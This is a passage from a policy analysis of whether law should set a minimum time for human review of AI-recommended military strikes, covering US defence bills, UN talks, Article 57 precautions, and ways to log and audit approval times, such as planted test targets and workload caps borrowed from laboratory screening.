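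The committee mainly followed another bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. Its draft repeats the Pentagon's existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to explain what this means. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or stop
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control
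- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets
- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

None of these requirements sets a minimum time or guarantees operators "enough" time, the wording in ARI's joint letter. Some still depend on time, because an operator has to reach the stop button before the missile launches and a supervisor has to read monitoring data before using it. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a half-second window fails the requirement for intervention, but would find little in the list to help decide whether five or twenty seconds is enough.

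The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon recorded review times there, researchers could examine whether officers approved bad recommendations more often when they hurried. The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for testing and would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That office could run the kind of experiment a time standard needs, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

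The draft's only absolute rule would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's wider ban on nuclear targeting. Elsewhere, the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

None of this is law yet. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved its own version of the act on 4 June. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still working towards a single text, so the Senate committee's AI provisions could change or disappear. Their sponsors may get another chance, because Democrats won both chambers in November and, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026),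 Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### The UN talks

The main international negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed them for more than a decade. Their latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

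Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. The reported terms of the compromise do not mention deliberation time.

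Even a strong treaty might not affect how people approve targets that software recommends. A draft definition from November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, covers systems that identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". If an officer approves a strike that Maven proposed, a human has intervened. Dorsey notes that the talks have dealt only with autonomous weapons since they began in 2013, and she wants other UN bodies to take up decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for discussions that covered military AI more broadly, but these were informal exchanges of views. Blanchard and Bruun ask states to consider whether decision-support systems need their own negotiating process.

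Autonomous weapons raise a different timing problem, because the user makes the legal judgement before activating the weapon, which may not strike until much later. Suppose an officer releases a drone at noon to hunt for military lorries on an empty road. By three o'clock, the road may be full of school buses. Blanchard and Bruun note that a long operation or a changing environment can make the original assessment obsolete. One common suggestion is to limit how long the weapon may operate and how far it may travel. The time limit sets a maximum period between the human judgement and the strike, whereas a decision floor sets a minimum. Both aim to ensure that somebody has properly considered the situation in which the weapon fires. A rule for decision-support systems might need both, since an approval can also become outdated while an aircraft is on its way.

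### Why drafters avoid a number, and what they lose

Drafters rarely explain why they leave out a number, but their proposals suggest some reasons. The most obvious is that the time needed varies so much. A ship under attack could be sunk if it had to wait as long as a planned raid on an apartment block requires, and a minimum short enough for the ship would be meaningless for the raid. ARI deals with this through exclusions and waivers, each of which needs its own definition. Writing "appropriate" or "necessary" is simpler and lets the meaning depend on the circumstances.

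Commanders could also come to rely on a number instead of the judgement it was meant to protect. Dorsey makes a similar criticism of the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a threshold for expected civilian deaths that some armed forces use. If the estimate for a strike falls below the threshold, an officer may be able to authorise the strike without asking a superior. Dorsey argues that this turns a legal and moral question, which commanders should answer case by case, into arithmetic. A commander might similarly treat a five-second wait as proof that a review was adequate. The comparison is imperfect because a casualty cutoff makes some strikes easier to approve, while a minimum time only forbids the quickest approvals. Congress could reduce the risk by stating that meeting the minimum does not show that a review was sufficient.

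Politics probably matters as well. In a bill that encourages autonomous weapons, the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted language about human judgement that the Pentagon already uses. A fixed delay would have given opponents a specific restriction to attack. At the UN, where one government can block an agreement, a figure in seconds would be easy to reject. Drafters who looked for evidence would also have found little to support any particular number.

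The main drawback of leaving out a number is that the rule becomes hard to enforce. Suppose an officer approves 40 targets in 20 minutes, an average of 30 seconds each. If the rule set a one-minute minimum, an inspector could quickly establish a violation from the system's log. If it required only "enough time", the inspector would have to work out how much time each of the 40 decisions needed, probably from classified evidence and after the strikes. The army could reply that these were simple cases. The officer in Gaza who said that junior militants did not merit hours of analysis would presumably have considered the short reviews sufficient.

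A general duty is also difficult to build into software, because an engineer can program a button to stay disabled for sixty seconds but not until the user has thought enough. And it gives less protection than a fixed delay to an officer whose superiors want more targets. The officer would find it easier to tell a general that the system won't allow approval yet than to say they don't feel they have had enough time.

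Singh's time test suggests a way to keep some of these advantages. Congress could impose a general duty to allow enough time and require the Pentagon to test each system, then set a minimum time for each type of decision and publish it or report it to Congress. Approving a strike in less than the minimum time would automatically break the rule, though a longer review could still be too short for a difficult case. The Pentagon would be tempted to set its own minimum low, but legislators could ask to see the error rates used to choose it.

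## Does the law of war already require time to deliberate?

The law of war sets no minimum time for approving an attack. It does require attackers to check what they are attacking, and Human Rights Watch infers that they must have time to do so. The most detailed rules on these checks are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. If Article 57 already forbids hasty approvals, a mandatory minimum time might only repeat it.

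### What Article 57 requires

People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The rule of proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

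All of these duties can take time. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that an attacker in doubt must obtain more information before striking. He criticises American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which relied partly on tracing satellite phones, because a phone may have changed hands. B. described the same weakness in Gaza. Information also goes out of date, so if time has passed since the planning, the attacker must check that the target has not changed.

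The duty to choose methods carefully can mean waiting for hours. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. An officer who destroys a weapons store at noon may break this duty, however long the officer deliberated, if a strike at midnight would have worked as well and the street would have been empty.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack can continue until the weapon lands. Quéguiner describes a pilot in NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia who noticed a church near his target after launching, and steered the weapon into some woods. On 14 April 1999, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they had already attacked several times was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, and called it off when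 they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles. Quéguiner thinks the pause was right but the planners could still be liable, because they should have had doubts before the first attack.

### Who has to follow it

Several major military powers, including the United States, Israel and Iran, have not joined the Protocol and are therefore not bound by the treaty. According to the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified it. India, Israel and Türkiye are not on the list. China, Russia, France, Britain and Ukraine are parties.

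These states still have similar duties under customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding without a treaty. Quéguiner argues that the duty to verify targets was already law before 1977 and that the Protocol only wrote it down. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts an obligation to take feasible precautions to verify targets and added a section about it to its Law of War Manual in 2023. The Israeli army says it assesses military advantage and expected civilian harm before each strike.

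### What counts as feasible and reasonable

The Protocol does not define "feasible", but some states did so when they joined. Britain's declaration, reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), defines it as what is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the moment, and counts both humanitarian and military concerns among those circumstances. An earlier British version mentioned the success of military operations but not humanitarian concerns, and critics feared that it would let armies put their own interests first.

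States also declared that commanders should answer only for what they could have known when they decided. In the declarations collected by the Dutch Treaty Database, Austria refers to the information "actually available" at the moment of decision. Belgium also counts only information available then, but defines this as information the commander could feasibly have obtained. Suppose that a drone could have circled a building for another five minutes and shown children in the yard. Under Austria's wording, an officer who approved the strike at once could say that this information was not available. Under Belgium's wording, it would matter whether the officer could have waited for it. Belgium's wording fits Article 57 better, because a duty to verify would mean little if people could escape it by not looking.

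Courts and military lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have decided. Dorsey describes this commander as trained, competent and in similar conditions. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An officer who has a ten-page file and reads only the confidence score would fail that test.

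Compliance with the rule depends on the harm expected before the strike, so the actual outcome neither puts a careful officer in breach nor excuses a careless one. But the crime of attacking civilians requires intent or recklessness, and the ICTY excluded mere negligence. According to Quéguiner, a negligent failure to take precautions can still make the state responsible. An officer who approves a queue of recommendations too quickly may therefore put their country in breach without committing this crime.

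### The argument that haste can be unlawful

The argument that Article 57 already forbids some quick approvals has four steps:

1. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and estimate the harm to civilians.
2. Verification takes time.
3. If waiting is feasible and would reveal more, the attacker must wait.
4. Approving a strike within seconds can therefore break the law.

The first step comes from the treaty, and the second is hard to deny, although the person who approves the strike need not be the one who spends the time. The duty to wait is more contestable, since Article 57 does not mention waiting. But if a drone can easily watch a building for ten more minutes, watching is a feasible way to verify the target. Quéguiner's rule that attackers in doubt must get more information also supports a duty to wait.

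The duty to wait needs a limit, because another hour of watching almost always reveals something. A reasonable commander would presumably stop waiting when more information was unlikely to change the decision, or when the danger of waiting outweighed its benefit. With that limit, the argument for a duty to wait seems sound.

Dorsey's account of proportionality gives another reason to take time. She argues that the commander has to weigh military advantage against civilian harm in each case, interpreting ambiguous information and adapting to changes. Drawing on conversations with senior military lawyers, she writes that this is difficult by design because the stakes are so high. A commander who just accepts a program's estimate has not done the weighing. Dorsey also worries that commanders who keep following recommendations may gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves, in which case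 giving them more time would help less.

### The reply that it depends

This argument is hard to turn into a fixed minimum because feasibility depends on the circumstances. Quéguiner accepts that a target that appears suddenly may require an "accelerated analysis" using criteria prepared in advance, though this must leave room for practical precautions. The law therefore allows faster procedures in the situations where they are most likely to fail. Quéguiner reports the claim that American estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 were fairly good for planned targets but often poor for sudden ones, because there was too little time.

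The American manual leaves commanders considerable freedom. The Department of Defense said in 2023 that the law of war lets them act "at the speed of relevance" if they assess the available information in good faith. According to a passage quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, they may attack despite some doubt if they have taken feasible precautions to verify the target. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that the law sets one threshold of certainty for every attack. If so, the law is very unlikely to require a fixed number of minutes for deliberation.

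The published defence of Israeli practice relies on the work done before the commander's final approval, which is the last of three human stages that the army describes. Defenders add that the army uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers. On this view, critics who time the final approval are measuring the wrong step. Quéguiner's analysis partly supports this. He says that commanders cannot be expected to know every target personally, and that the intelligence services are responsible if they supply unreliable information.

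This is a good defence of a quick approval only if somebody did the earlier work. If officers adopted Lavender's names without looking at the intelligence behind them, as some told +972 Magazine, the final approver had little to rely on. The army denies this, so much of the disagreement is about what happened rather than what the law requires.

Dorsey's account does conflict with the defence over how much a commander can delegate. If an analyst establishes on Monday that a building contains rockets, the commander can rely on that finding, but must still judge whether destroying the rockets justifies the expected deaths of three neighbours. The commander could make that judgement on Monday too, and then need only confirm on Thursday that nothing has changed. Her account therefore requires the commander to weigh the strike at some point, but does not rule out a short final approval.

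It is less clear whether a shortage of staff makes a longer review infeasible. Quéguiner says that armies need not own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, but must use the most effective means reasonably available. By analogy, the law probably does not oblige a general to hire more analysts. But the general can postpone strikes on targets that nobody has had time to verify, unless delay would be dangerous. The shortage limits how many strikes the army can lawfully carry out, and should not lower the standard of verification for each one.

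Some military lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to carry it out. Software that could do the analysis well enough might then satisfy the rule in milliseconds. The treaty does address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests people, but they could use software to do the analysis. Blanchard and Bruun leave open how far users may rely on such systems to meet their legal duties. They warn that a person who relies too much on these systems could become a "passive approver".

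### The same ten seconds, twice

Suppose that software flags a warehouse on the edge of town because lorries have been unloading crates there. For four days, analysts watch it by drone and compare the footage with intercepted calls and an informant's report. They conclude that the warehouse holds rockets. A lawyer reviews the file, and the staff estimate that a strike at 2 a.m. would probably harm nobody outside the building. The commander reads their findings in the afternoon and decides that the strike would be proportionate. At 2 a.m. the commander looks at the live video, sees an empty yard and approves the strike in ten seconds. This is very likely lawful, because the commander only had to check in those ten seconds that nothing had changed. If a bus had just pulled into the yard, the commander would have had to suspend the attack.

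Suppose the commander sees a second warehouse one minute after the software flags it. The screen shows some lorries and a score of 94 per cent. Nobody has checked what is in the crates or who works inside. The lorries are parked, the drone has fuel for two more hours and no troops are in danger. If the commander approves this strike in ten seconds as well, it is doubtful that anyone did everything feasible to verify the target. Waiting would have carried little risk and might have revealed that the crates held civilian goods such as flour.

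Urgency could change the answer. If rockets were being fired from the yard towards a town, the launches would be strong evidence that the site was military, and more people could die with each minute of waiting. Ten seconds might then be all that was feasible, although the commander would still have to consider the civilians nearby.

### What a floor would add

A five-second minimum would allow both of the ten-second approvals. Approving an unchecked, non-urgent target in four seconds almost certainly breaches the duty to verify already, and approving one in six seconds probably does too. A minimum that short would prohibit very little that the law of war permits.

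A statutory minimum would, however, make some breaches much easier to prove, because an investigator could rely on the system's log instead of having to show that waiting was feasible. An American statute would also apply to American officers whether or not the United States ratifies the Protocol, and Congress could attach penalties for carelessness that falls short of recklessness. A commander who wanted to go faster would need a waiver, instead of arguing afterwards that waiting had not been feasible. The minimum would not replace the international duties, so an officer who waited five seconds and learned nothing would still breach them.

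A ten-minute minimum would prevent the hasty approval of the second warehouse. But if the clock started when the commander opened the final approval screen, it would also delay the lawful confirmation at 2 a.m., perhaps until people began arriving for work. Starting the clock when the software first flagged the building would avoid that delay, but then a file could meet the requirement even if nobody read it for four days.

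## How would a minimum time be measured and audited?

An inspector could not enforce a minimum time without knowing when to start and stop the clock. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), does not specify when its five-second window starts. In a later post, ARI starts the clock when the machine makes its recommendation, which could sit in a queue for hours before anyone sees it.

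### One strike, nine times

The clock could start when the software creates the recommendation, when it appears on somebody's screen, or when the reviewer opens the file. It could stop at the approval, the release of the weapon or the impact. Here is an invented log of one strike on a parked lorry:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:10:00 | The software creates the recommendation |
| 01:42:00 | The recommendation appears in an officer's queue |
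| 01:42:50 | The officer opens the file |
| 01:42:55 | The officer starts the drone video |
| 01:43:03 | The officer closes the video |
| 01:43:10 | The officer approves the strike |
| 01:51:10 | An aircraft releases the bomb |
| 01:51:40 | The bomb hits the lorry |

The officer approved the strike 33 minutes and 10 seconds after the software created the recommendation, 70 seconds after it appeared on the screen, and 20 seconds after opening the file. Under a one-minute legal minimum, the approval would comply if the clock started when the recommendation was created or displayed, but not if it started when the officer opened the file. If the clock ran until weapon release or impact instead of approval, the strike would comply from any of the three starting points, because the aircraft needed eight minutes to get into position.

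That is probably the best measure for a queue of recommendations, but it doesn't suit every system. The crew of an air-defence battery may watch a single display where tracks appear already marked as hostile, with no file to open. There the clock should start when the track appears. Under a veto rule, no approval marks the end of the deliberation time, so it should be measured from when the operator sees the recommendation to the last moment at which they could still stop the weapon.

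Drafters would also have to decide whether a change to the recommendation restarts the clock. Suppose the lorry drives off and the software updates its position every two seconds. If every update restarted the clock, the officer could never approve the strike. If no update did, the software could replace the lorry with a different vehicle at the fifty-ninth second and the officer could approve a strike on that vehicle at the sixtieth. A sensible rule would restart the clock when the target's identity, the expected civilian harm or the proposed weapon changed, but not when only the coordinates did.

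### What a screen log shows about attention

In the invented log, the elapsed time was over half an hour, counting from the creation of the recommendation. The officer spent at most 20 seconds reviewing it, since they could have been talking to a colleague during that time, and the video was open for only eight of those seconds.

The time between opening a file and approving a strike can overstate how long an officer spent reviewing it. If an officer opens ten files at once, waits a minute and approves all ten, each record shows a one-minute review, though the officer had an average of six seconds per target. Software can correct for this by counting only the time when a file is at the front of the screen and the officer is active. It can also record whether the officer played the video, zoomed in or opened the estimate of civilian harm.

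A log like this can show that a review was inadequate more easily than it can show that one was careful. If the officer never opened the drone video on that system, an investigator can be fairly sure that the officer didn't watch it there. If the video played for a full minute, the investigator still can't tell whether the officer was paying attention. Eye-tracking equipment could show where the officer looked, but not what the officer understood. In ARI's example, the officer had time to read only the confidence score, yet the system's log showed a normal approval.

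A screen log can also miss useful checks. In a scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software. The ally's analysts have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander radios a legal officer to ask which country's standard applies, then radios the ally's intelligence staff to question them. These are the most useful checks in the scenario, but a screen log would show no activity while the commander made them.

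One procedure the article suggests would leave a better record. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each item by name before authorising the strike. A voice recording could show that the commander had at least heard the main facts. However, people can recite a checklist without thinking, particularly after dozens of targets in one night.

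### Records that nobody can quietly change

An audit of approval times needs records that the unit under inspection cannot rewrite. A common way to protect a log is to link its entries. The software puts each new entry through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, and H is the hash function. If someone later changed the approval time from 01:43:10 to 01:44:10, that entry's hash would change, and so would every hash after it. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the unit should send the latest hash to an outside inspector at regular intervals. The inspector would learn nothing about the targets from the hash, but could later use it to check that the entries up to that point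 had not been changed.

This protects an entry only after the system has made it. It cannot correct a time recorded by a wrong clock or reveal an approval that a commander gave by telephone. Drafters would therefore need to require synchronised clocks and forbid weapon release without a matching approval in the log, with some provision for units that have lost their connection.

The record must also show whether a machine made a recommendation, which the US military has not always been able to establish. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). One of the strikes hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman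 al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

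These answers are hard to reconcile. The second answer may mean only that the press office could not match Moore's remark to a list of strikes. But if the file on the strike had named the software that proposed or checked the target, nobody would have needed to interpret her remark. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says none has examined the technology used to select the target.

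Labelling the software's contribution should be feasible. According to Airwars, the US agency that took over Project Maven uses AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. A strike record could include this label. The Cove proposes a review record for each AI-derived strike that would name the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. An auditor could add approval times to that record and compare strikes on targets recommended by software with other strikes.

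The Cove also points out that armies are worse off without such records. +972 Magazine says Israeli reviews of Lavender's selections were too short. The army says its procedures were adequate, but it has not documented them in a way that an independent reviewer could test. Protected logs would settle much of that dispute, at least for those allowed to read them.

### A cluster just above the minimum

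An auditor with reliable times could look at their distribution. Suppose two units work under a one-minute minimum, which the software enforces by disabling the approval button for sixty seconds after an officer opens a file. Each unit approves 500 strikes:

| Seconds from opening to approval | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 310 | 22 |
| 65–89 | 60 | 93 |
| 90–119 | 50 | 120 |
| 120–179 | 45 | 140 |
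| 180 or more | 35 | 125 |

Both units comply with the rule in every case, but Unit A's officers appear to have been waiting for the button to become active. They gave 62 per cent of their approvals, about 310, in the first five seconds after it did. In the next 25 seconds they gave 60 approvals, or about 12 for every five seconds. At that rate, the auditor would have expected about 12 in the first five seconds too, so Unit A has roughly 298 more than expected. The same calculation for Unit B gives an excess of about three.

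The cluster doesn't prove that their reviews were poor, because an officer may have finished a thorough check of a simple target after 40 seconds and spent the other 20 waiting. The auditor should look at what officers did during the minute. If they played the video and read the estimate of civilian harm before pausing, the minimum may be too long for those cases. If most of them clicked repeatedly on the disabled button from the third second onwards, they had probably made up their minds before looking at the evidence. The software would have to record those early clicks, which a simple log of approvals would leave out.

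Without that extra detail, a minimum time can make auditing harder. A two-second approval stands out in the records when there is no minimum. Once there is one, the same officer can still decide after two seconds and wait for the approval button to unlock, and the log will show a 61-second review. A commander who knows that auditors look for clusters of similar times could also tell officers to vary theirs, which would hide the pattern without making anyone review more carefully.

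Comparing easy cases with difficult ones would help. Officers who read the evidence would normally take longer over an apartment block than over a lorry in an empty desert. If Unit B took about two minutes over both, its distribution of review times would deserve a closer look, even though it seems reasonable overall.

### How often people reject a recommendation

Auditors can also check how often reviewers reject the machine's recommendations, but they need to know how often the software is wrong to interpret the result. An officer who rejects 2 recommendations out of 500 may be approving them with little scrutiny, or the software may be excellent. At the 90 per cent accuracy that Israeli officers reported for Lavender, about 50 of the 500 would be wrong, so the officer would have approved at least about 48 wrong recommendations. If the software were right 99.6 per cent of the time, two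 rejections would be about the right number.

An officer can reject the right number of targets and still decide badly, for example by rejecting 50 valid targets and approving all 50 errors. A quota for rejections would encourage this. Auditors should count requests for more information separately, since an officer who asks for another hour of drone footage of a doubtful target has done something useful without rejecting it.

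Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer can estimate the errors that reviewers miss. A technician examines each patient's cells under a microscope and decides whether they appear normal. American federal rules in the eCFR require a second qualified person to re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases that the technician judged negative. The laboratory picks cases at random and also includes patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. It may not report the results for the selected cases until the second examination is complete.

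The rules concentrate on negative results because nobody would otherwise look at those slides again, whereas a supervisor confirms the abnormal ones. For lethal strikes, the approvals are what need re-examining. Suppose an independent team reviews 50 of a unit's 500 approvals and finds that 5 had insufficient evidence. The best estimate is that 10 per cent of all the approvals were unsound, although with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent. The team could review planned strikes before the aircraft took off, as the laboratories recheck slides before reporting results. It would have to review urgent strikes afterwards, when its findings could improve later decisions but could not protect anyone from the strike under review.

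### Planting false targets

Auditors could measure vigilance more directly by planting errors. Airports do this with the officers who check X-ray images of luggage, using a technique called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag, or shows a complete image of a bag that contains one, and records whether the officer reacts.

In a 2015 regulation on aviation security, the European Commission set conditions for these tests. The system must not warn the screener that a false image is coming. After the screener responds or fails to respond, it displays a message that stays up until the screener clears it. Each screener must log in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. A national authority checks that the images are realistic and up to date. If the images show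 complete bags, the library should be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same one twice in a year.

The technique can also be used when a machine does part of the screening. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for screeners using the CTX 5000, a baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically. These screeners' work is closer to that of an officer who reviews targets flagged by software.

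A military version might mix 40 false targets and 40 sound ones into the thousand or so recommendations that an officer reviews in several months, with the testers knowing which are which. Suppose Officers C and D each reject 30 of the 40 false targets, but C also rejects 4 of the sound ones and D rejects 20. Both catch 75 per cent of the errors, but D does so partly by being readier to reject any target. The sensitivity measure that Bryant and Smith used in their shooting game, d′ = z(H) − z(F), accounts for this difference. Here H is the share of false targets rejected and F is the share of sound targets rejected. Officer C scores z(0.75) − z(0.10) = 1.96 and Officer D scores z(0.75) − z(0.50) = 0.67, so C is much better at telling a bad recommendation from a good one.

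The auditor could then compare accuracy with review time. If Officer C approved 8 of the 10 missed errors within five seconds of the button becoming active, but usually spent two minutes on the errors that were caught, hurried reviews would be a likely cause, though not a certain one, because a convincing error might simply look easy. With only forty tests, an officer who catches 30 errors could have a true rate from about 59 to 87 per cent. An auditor should therefore be cautious about ranking individuals on so few tests, and would do better to compare whole units or versions of the software.

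The serious danger is that somebody bombs a planted target. When an airport screener misses a projected bomb, the worst direct result of the test is an embarrassing message. If an officer approves a false target and the software fails to remove it, an aircraft could attack a real building. Such tests are safest in an exercise, or at an early stage of review with other people and a separate system between the file and the weapon. But neither setting quite reproduces the final approval, because officers in an exercise know they are being tested, and an officer at an early stage may be less careful because others will check the file later.

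The false targets must also contain the kinds of mistakes the software makes. A picture of a school bus labelled as a tank would catch only the most careless reviewers. A file on a militant whose phone now belongs to his brother would be a fairer test, if it contained some clue that the phone had changed hands.

### Limiting the number of decisions instead

The federal rules on cervical smears also regulate time, but by capping the rate. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work, which averages 4 minutes and 48 seconds per slide at the maximum rate. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may examine 50. The limit applies to each person across all laboratories, so a technician cannot screen 100 slides for one employer and another 100 for a different employer in the same 24 hours.

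A rate cap lets the reviewer spend twenty seconds on an easy case and save the rest of the time for a difficult one, which a fixed minimum does not. An army that limited each officer to 40 targets in an eight-hour shift would allow an average of 12 minutes per target. But the officer could still approve any one of them in a second, or rush through all 40 early in the shift. A law could sensibly include both a cap, to prevent an impossible workload, and a minimum, to prevent instant approvals.

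The federal rules describe 100 slides as "an absolute maximum" that laboratories must not use as a performance target. Each laboratory has to set a lower limit for any technician whose work requires it, based on the re-examined negative cases and a supervisor's corrections. It must also reassess everyone's limit at least every six months. An army could set officers' limits the same way, using planted targets and second reviews. An officer who missed too many errors would get fewer files per shift than the legal maximum allows.

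Machines complicate workload limits in laboratories too. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that the 100-slide limit long predates devices that help screen the slides. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such device in 2003, it allowed up to 200 slides a day, and about five years later it gave a competing device a limit of 170. A military tester might likewise set a separate minimum time for each targeting program.

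The laboratory rules count review time rather than elapsed time. Laboratories must record how many slides each person examined in 24 hours and how many hours they spent examining them. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed revising the state's standards to exclude breaks and other duties from those hours. The revision also appears to lower the state's maximum for gynaecological slides from 100 to 80. The records would still not establish that a technician was concentrating.

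The federal inspection report *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) cites a laboratory for lacking procedures to reduce the workload limit for people who worked shorter hours and to keep records of slides and hours. If a laboratory refuses to let inspectors in, the government can suspend its certificate before holding a hearing. The government also publishes an annual list of laboratories it has penalised. An effective audit of military approvals would need similar powers, but most of the evidence would be secret.

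### Who could inspect a classified strike

The military can investigate itself using classified material. After US forces mistook a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, for an Al Qaeda target and killed him, the Department of Defense had a team review classified and unclassified information. The team concluded that the strike had complied with the law of war. Central Command said it could not publish many of the findings, so outsiders have to take much of that conclusion on trust.

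The Pentagon's inspector general would be a more independent auditor and has staff who can read classified files. In May 2026, according to Military Times, the inspector general reported that the Pentagon had lost or reassigned people who worked on preventing civilian harm, and had stopped funding a platform for managing data on such harm. An auditor would need that kind of staff and database to compare approval times with the results of strikes. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asked at the September hearing how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

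Some of the bills introduced in 2026 would give auditors better records. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it should apply to a program like Maven. It would require records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and "human operator actions", in enough detail for a review after the engagement. The operator's actions matter most for measuring time, because the data and logic show only what the machine did. But the bill does not mention time stamps, and it requires the records only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Pentagon could arguably comply by recording that an officer pressed "approve", without recording when the officer opened the file.

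Kelly's bill would also make the Pentagon report failures in the interaction between people and machines to a central repository, and brief the congressional defence committees on them in secret at least twice a year. At those briefings, the committees could ask for the distribution of approval times. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also require records of decision-making and target selection and, MeriTalk reports, would protect whistleblowers and give them anonymous channels. An officer could use such a channel to report that a commander had told the unit to open files early and let the minimum time pass, which an auditor might not be able to tell from the log.

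A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would instead require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI for the first five years after enactment (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). An auditor could confirm this fairly easily by looking for such a source in the file. The bill would also direct the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force (Small Wars Journal, *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, 2026). An auditor could use those names to measure each person's review time separately, rather than timing only the last person to approve a strike.

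Summary figures could inform the public without revealing any individual file. The Department of Defense already sends Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the September hearing that it include whether AI was involved. The same report could give the number of approvals for each system, the median review time and the share of reviews that ended within five seconds of the minimum. These figures would not identify a target or a sensor. The Pentagon would have a stronger case for keeping the results of planted tests secret, because an enemy who knew which false targets American officers tended to approve could try to create more of them.

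## Do people check a machine's advice better when they are made to wait?

A minimum deliberation time protects civilians only if reviewers use it to catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, varying how long they have to review it, and counting how many errors they accept. Most of these experiments use paid online participants rather than soldiers. Extra time helped in some of them, but much seems to depend on whether people start thinking before or after they see the advice. A minimum deliberation time begins after the machine gives its recommendation.

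### Cadets, aircraft and wrong advice

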